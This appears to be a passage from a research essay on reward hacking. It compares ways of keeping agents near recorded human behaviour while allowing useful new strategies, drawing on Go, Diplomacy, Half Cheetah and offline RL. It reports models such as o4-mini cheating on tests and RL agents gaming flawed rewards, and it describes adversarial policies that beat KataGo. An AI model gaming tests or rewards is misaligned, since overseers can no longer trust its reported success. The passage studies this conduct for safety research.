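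Some cheating in the record can help an observer infer the goal. If people cheat 1.2% of the time and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, cheating appears to be worth 4.4 points less than honest work. If nobody cheats, the record sets no lower limit on the value of cheating. But o4-mini cheated when it couldn't solve the problem, so it was choosing between cheating and failing. An observer who overlooks this could badly misjudge how much it valued honest work. The disapproval in the synthetic documents was better evidence of what people want, but the reward in those experiments didn't use it.

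Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns behaviour that a record can't rule out because nothing like it has happened. Cheating on tests has happened often, so the cases here don't confirm the theorem. Their pessimistic imitator would also fail here. If the people in the record cheat 1.2% of the time, the correct hypothesis assigns cheating that probability, and the imitator may cheat without asking anyone.

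Supporters of live judgement have an easier case with known exploits, because a monitor can look for them. In the number game, every cheat required changing one of the files, which a simple comparison could detect. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected cheats, Qwen2.5-7B's gaming fell below 20% and its true reward kept improving. But a correct reward may suppress an exploit without removing the model's knowledge of it. Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the true reward, and its gaming rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, though it had taken 164 to develop the first time.

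### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of these experiments removed exploits from the pretraining text. Khalifa and colleagues cleaned only the later training examples, and Hu and colleagues filtered only the conversations they used to teach their models to follow instructions. A decisive test would train three otherwise identical models from scratch, one on ordinary text, one on text cleared of both descriptions and examples of exploits, and one on the cleared text with a known amount of exploits put back. All three would then train on the same gameable reward, with and without a penalty for distance from their starting policy.

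If the model trained on a record cleared of exploits were the only one that didn't game its proxy, the record would be the main source of the exploits, and clearing it would make staying close to recorded behaviour much safer. If that model found the same exploits later than the others, the record would only have sped up their discovery. The Olmo models are natural candidates for this test because their developers have published the whole training process, but training several models from scratch is expensive.

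Clearing the text completely may also be impossible. A programming manual has to explain that a certain exit signal means success, and a capable model could work out the exploit from that. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a scoring system with a flaw that no existing text describes. They would also need models able to find exploits, and runs long enough for them to do so. Six of the eight models in the number game never learned to cheat without examples, even though nobody had cleared their original training text. So if one of those six were trained on cleared text, it could stay honest for reasons unrelated to the record.

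## Whether useful new strategies can be kept while harmful ones are blocked

Removing exploits from a record of behaviour would make it safer to copy, but an agent limited to that record still couldn't do anything new. The same search finds both exploits and strategies better than any person's, so a rule that blocks strategies just for being new would block the useful ones too.

Suppose a model of human behaviour gives two strategies, one a real improvement and the other an exploit, a probability of one in 10,000 each, and the proxy gives both the same high score. An agent that always uses either one has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the model, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can use each at most once in 1,000 decisions on average. If the designers relax either limit enough to allow the improvement, they also allow the exploit. No rule that depends only on probability and proxy score can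 treat the two strategies differently, so the designers need other evidence of what each is worth.

### New strategies in Go

In the board game Go, the result of each game supplies this evidence. The designers want the program to win, so they can let it depart from human play and see whether it wins more. AlphaGo won a game in which top players had taken its 37th move for a blunder. Later programs learned by playing against themselves (self-play), without studying human games. One of these, KataGo, beat an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

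Against a single fixed opponent, however, winning is only a proxy for playing well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker in many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker began with a random network, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

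Wang and colleagues distinguish an exploit from real strength by noting that the attacker beats the Go program KataGo, which beats professionals, yet loses to amateurs. If the attacker were simply a better player than KataGo, it should have beaten the amateurs too. The same test works outside Go. An exploit usually depends on a flaw in one particular scorer, so a strategy that does well under one scorer and badly under another deserves suspicion.

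But the second scorer must not share the flaw. Human experts learned the attacker's strategy and consistently beat several other superhuman programs with it, so a designer who had checked the strategy only against those programs might have concluded that it was brilliant.

KataGo's developer later added positions based on the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result, and also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new attackers still found ways to win:

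| Defence | New attacker's method | Positions searched per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions (December 2023) | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions (May 2024) | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captures a ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, tested against the final attacker | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 42% |

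The attacker with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, and people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never learn to punish certain mistakes.

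These results are discouraging for the idea of having people judge new strategies as they appear. The rules of Go gave a correct verdict on every game, which no human judge can guarantee, yet nine rounds of such verdicts did not protect against the next variant. However, the new attackers trained against a program that had stopped learning. The experiment therefore shows that past judgements don't protect a frozen scorer, as Ibarz and colleagues had found with Atari games, but it leaves open whether judges who keep working would fall behind.

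### Staying near human play in Diplomacy

In some games, new strategies fail because the other players don't understand them. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and often need one another's support. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and can communicate only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, an agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed among six agents trained on human data. DORA had apparently learned ways of playing that worked mainly among its own copies.

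Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play can be enough in Go but not in Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, ideal self-play leads to a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Cooperation removes this guarantee, because players can cooperate under many different conventions and people use only a few. For example, agents that invented a language together would be very unlikely to invent English.

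Their own agent, Diplodocus, therefore maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score in the game and τ is a policy that imitates people. This is the same kind of penalty that developers use for language models. When Diplodocus plans, it assumes that the other players have various values of λ, some of them high, so that they play much as people do. It uses a low λ for its own moves, which gives it more freedom to depart from human play. A penalty of this kind seems to be necessary throughout training, because agents that started from an imitation of people and then trained by ordinary self-play still drifted away from human conventions.

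In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one computer player and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. By Elo rating, which estimates skill from results, they ranked first and third. DORA's weak results came from games against other programs, so comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but their results fit the explanation well.

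Staying near human behaviour can improve performance as well as limit it. But Diplodocus had the right reward, since its designers wanted a high score in Diplomacy. The human games were useful because they showed how people would respond to its moves. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that a penalty for departing from human behaviour can block exploits of a faulty reward.

### The cheetah that learned to cartwheel

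Half Cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to run to the right as fast as possible. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used a program to choose a learning algorithm's settings, which are usually chosen by hand. The best settings earned about ten times as much reward as those chosen by a human expert. Some agents did repeated cartwheels instead of running, which let them build up far more speed. In one experiment, the top five agents averaged a score of about 50,000. Some went so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error.

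The researchers describe this result as both a success and an exploit. The paper presents the agent as so successful that it broke the simulator, but also reports that the algorithm had discovered a bug. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, an article about the work, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the cartwheel "exploitative" and then cite it as a sign that existing algorithms have untapped potential.

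Both views can be right, because the cartwheel and the overflow are separate matters. A speed that grows until the simulator fails is an error, but the cartwheel might still be a fast way to move. A designer could test this by running the same policy in a more accurate simulator, or on a real robot, and measuring its speed again. Even if the cartwheel worked there, its value would depend on the robot's purpose, since it might be ideal in a race but useless for carrying a camera. The reward function contains only speed, so somebody has to specify that purpose.

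One of the tuning methods prevented the cartwheel without anyone having decided that it was bad. It returned agents to an earlier version whenever their performance dropped sharply, and an agent's performance has to drop before it can learn the cartwheel. These agents reliably learned to run fast, and most scored around 10,000, though the comparison with 50,000 is only rough because they came from an experiment that tuned different settings. The rule blocked the cartwheel without losing anything useful if it was an exploit, but gave up most of the available reward if it was a real improvement.

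### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

A record can also protect an agent by leaving it few ways to go wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record and can't try anything new during training. Most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to actions that lead to situations missing from the record.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in such records with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In Hopper, the robot task from Carey's experiments, agents with the wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the record. Some did better than agents trained on the true reward and stayed upright for longer.

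The explanation lies in how researchers collected the records. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so a pessimistic agent, with no record of what follows, expects the worst after a fall. It learns to stay upright whatever the reward is. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the record a "survival instinct". Simple copying doesn't produce it, because a sequence of familiar actions can still end in an unfamiliar situation. In these records, the longest runs were also the best, so an agent that stayed upright usually performed well too.

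A wrong reward can provably lead to a nearly optimal and safe policy if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the record of behaviour it learns from meets two conditions. The record must include the actions of the best policy, and every policy that keeps to the record and scores well on the wrong reward must be nearly as good as the best one. The second condition is harder to meet. It failed when the records came from many different policies, because an agent could then stay within the record and still behave badly. It also failed for most of the Half Cheetah records, in which every run lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained on the wrong rewards there mostly did no better than plain imitation. One popular algorithm, CQL, failed almost completely on another walking task.

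In the three-strategy example, an offline agent with a reversed reward would always pick A. It would earn 5 instead of the 6 available from B, but it would never use C. If the population had often tried C and suffered for it, an agent with the true reward could learn from the record to avoid C. But an agent with the reversed reward would then always pick C, because C would look best. A broader record is therefore more useful with a good reward but gives less protection against a bad one.

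Li and colleagues also warn that if a record is biased against what the designers want, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. In their safety experiments, they deleted every unsafe step from a set of records and trained ordinary offline algorithms on what remained. These did about as well as specialised safe algorithms, though not on every task. The method works only if somebody has already identified the unsafe steps.

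### What each approach gives up

The table compares how much performance each approach gives up in the three-strategy example, assuming that the agent makes 1,000 choices and that any judges are always right.

| Approach | Average true reward if C is worth −10 | Average true reward if C is worth +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | −10 | 10 |
| Stay close: quantilizer based on the imitator, q = 0.1 | 5.84 | 6.04 |
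| Infer the goal from people's choices | 5 | 5 |
| Infer the goal cautiously from the written reward | 6 | 6 |
| Distrust the record: use a pessimistic imitator as the base policy | 6 | 6 |
| Judge every new attempt | 5.98 | 10 |
| Judge one attempt in 100 | 4.4 | 10 |

Of the approaches that avoid most of the loss from a bad C, only live judgement also gets the full benefit of a good one. The others give up about four points per choice, or more if the agent mistakes people's habits for their goals. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an agent near a base policy "limits the upside of RL", and their own remedy does too.

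The table makes live judgement look better than it is, because it excludes cases where a single use of C is disastrous or where the judges can't see all of the harm. It also leaves out the time the judges spend and the queries a pessimistic imitator makes.

A developer could combine the approaches by letting an agent search freely in a simulator but restricting it to recorded behaviour in the real world. People would judge the new strategies it finds and add the good ones to the record. The agent could then do better than people without using strategies in the real world that nobody had reviewed. This would be slower than free search and would miss harms that the simulator leaves out. It would also fail if the judges shared a blind spot with the proxy, as the other Go programs did with KataGo.

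### A test for separating good novelty from bad

Carey compared methods by average true reward, as did Laidlaw and colleagues. That average doesn't show whether a method can distinguish useful new strategies from harmful ones. If a test contains mostly exploits, a method that refuses everything new will score well, and if it contains mostly improvements, a method that accepts everything will.

A better test would include both useful and harmful new strategies, with their true rewards known to the researchers but hidden from the method. For example, the researchers could plant 20 improvements and 20 exploits in a simulator, all with the same proxy reward and none in the recorded behaviour, and count how many of each the trained agents use. If the method responds only to novelty, the agents would use both kinds at about the same rate, however strict its settings. If the agents used 15 of the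 improvements and 2 of the exploits, the method would be distinguishing between them.

The Go results suggest that researchers should also search for new exploits once the method is final, since success against known ones proves little. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest a further check: training the same agents on zero, random and reversed rewards. If the agents still avoid the exploits, the protection probably comes from the record and the algorithm's pessimism, not from any ability to judge a new strategy's worth.
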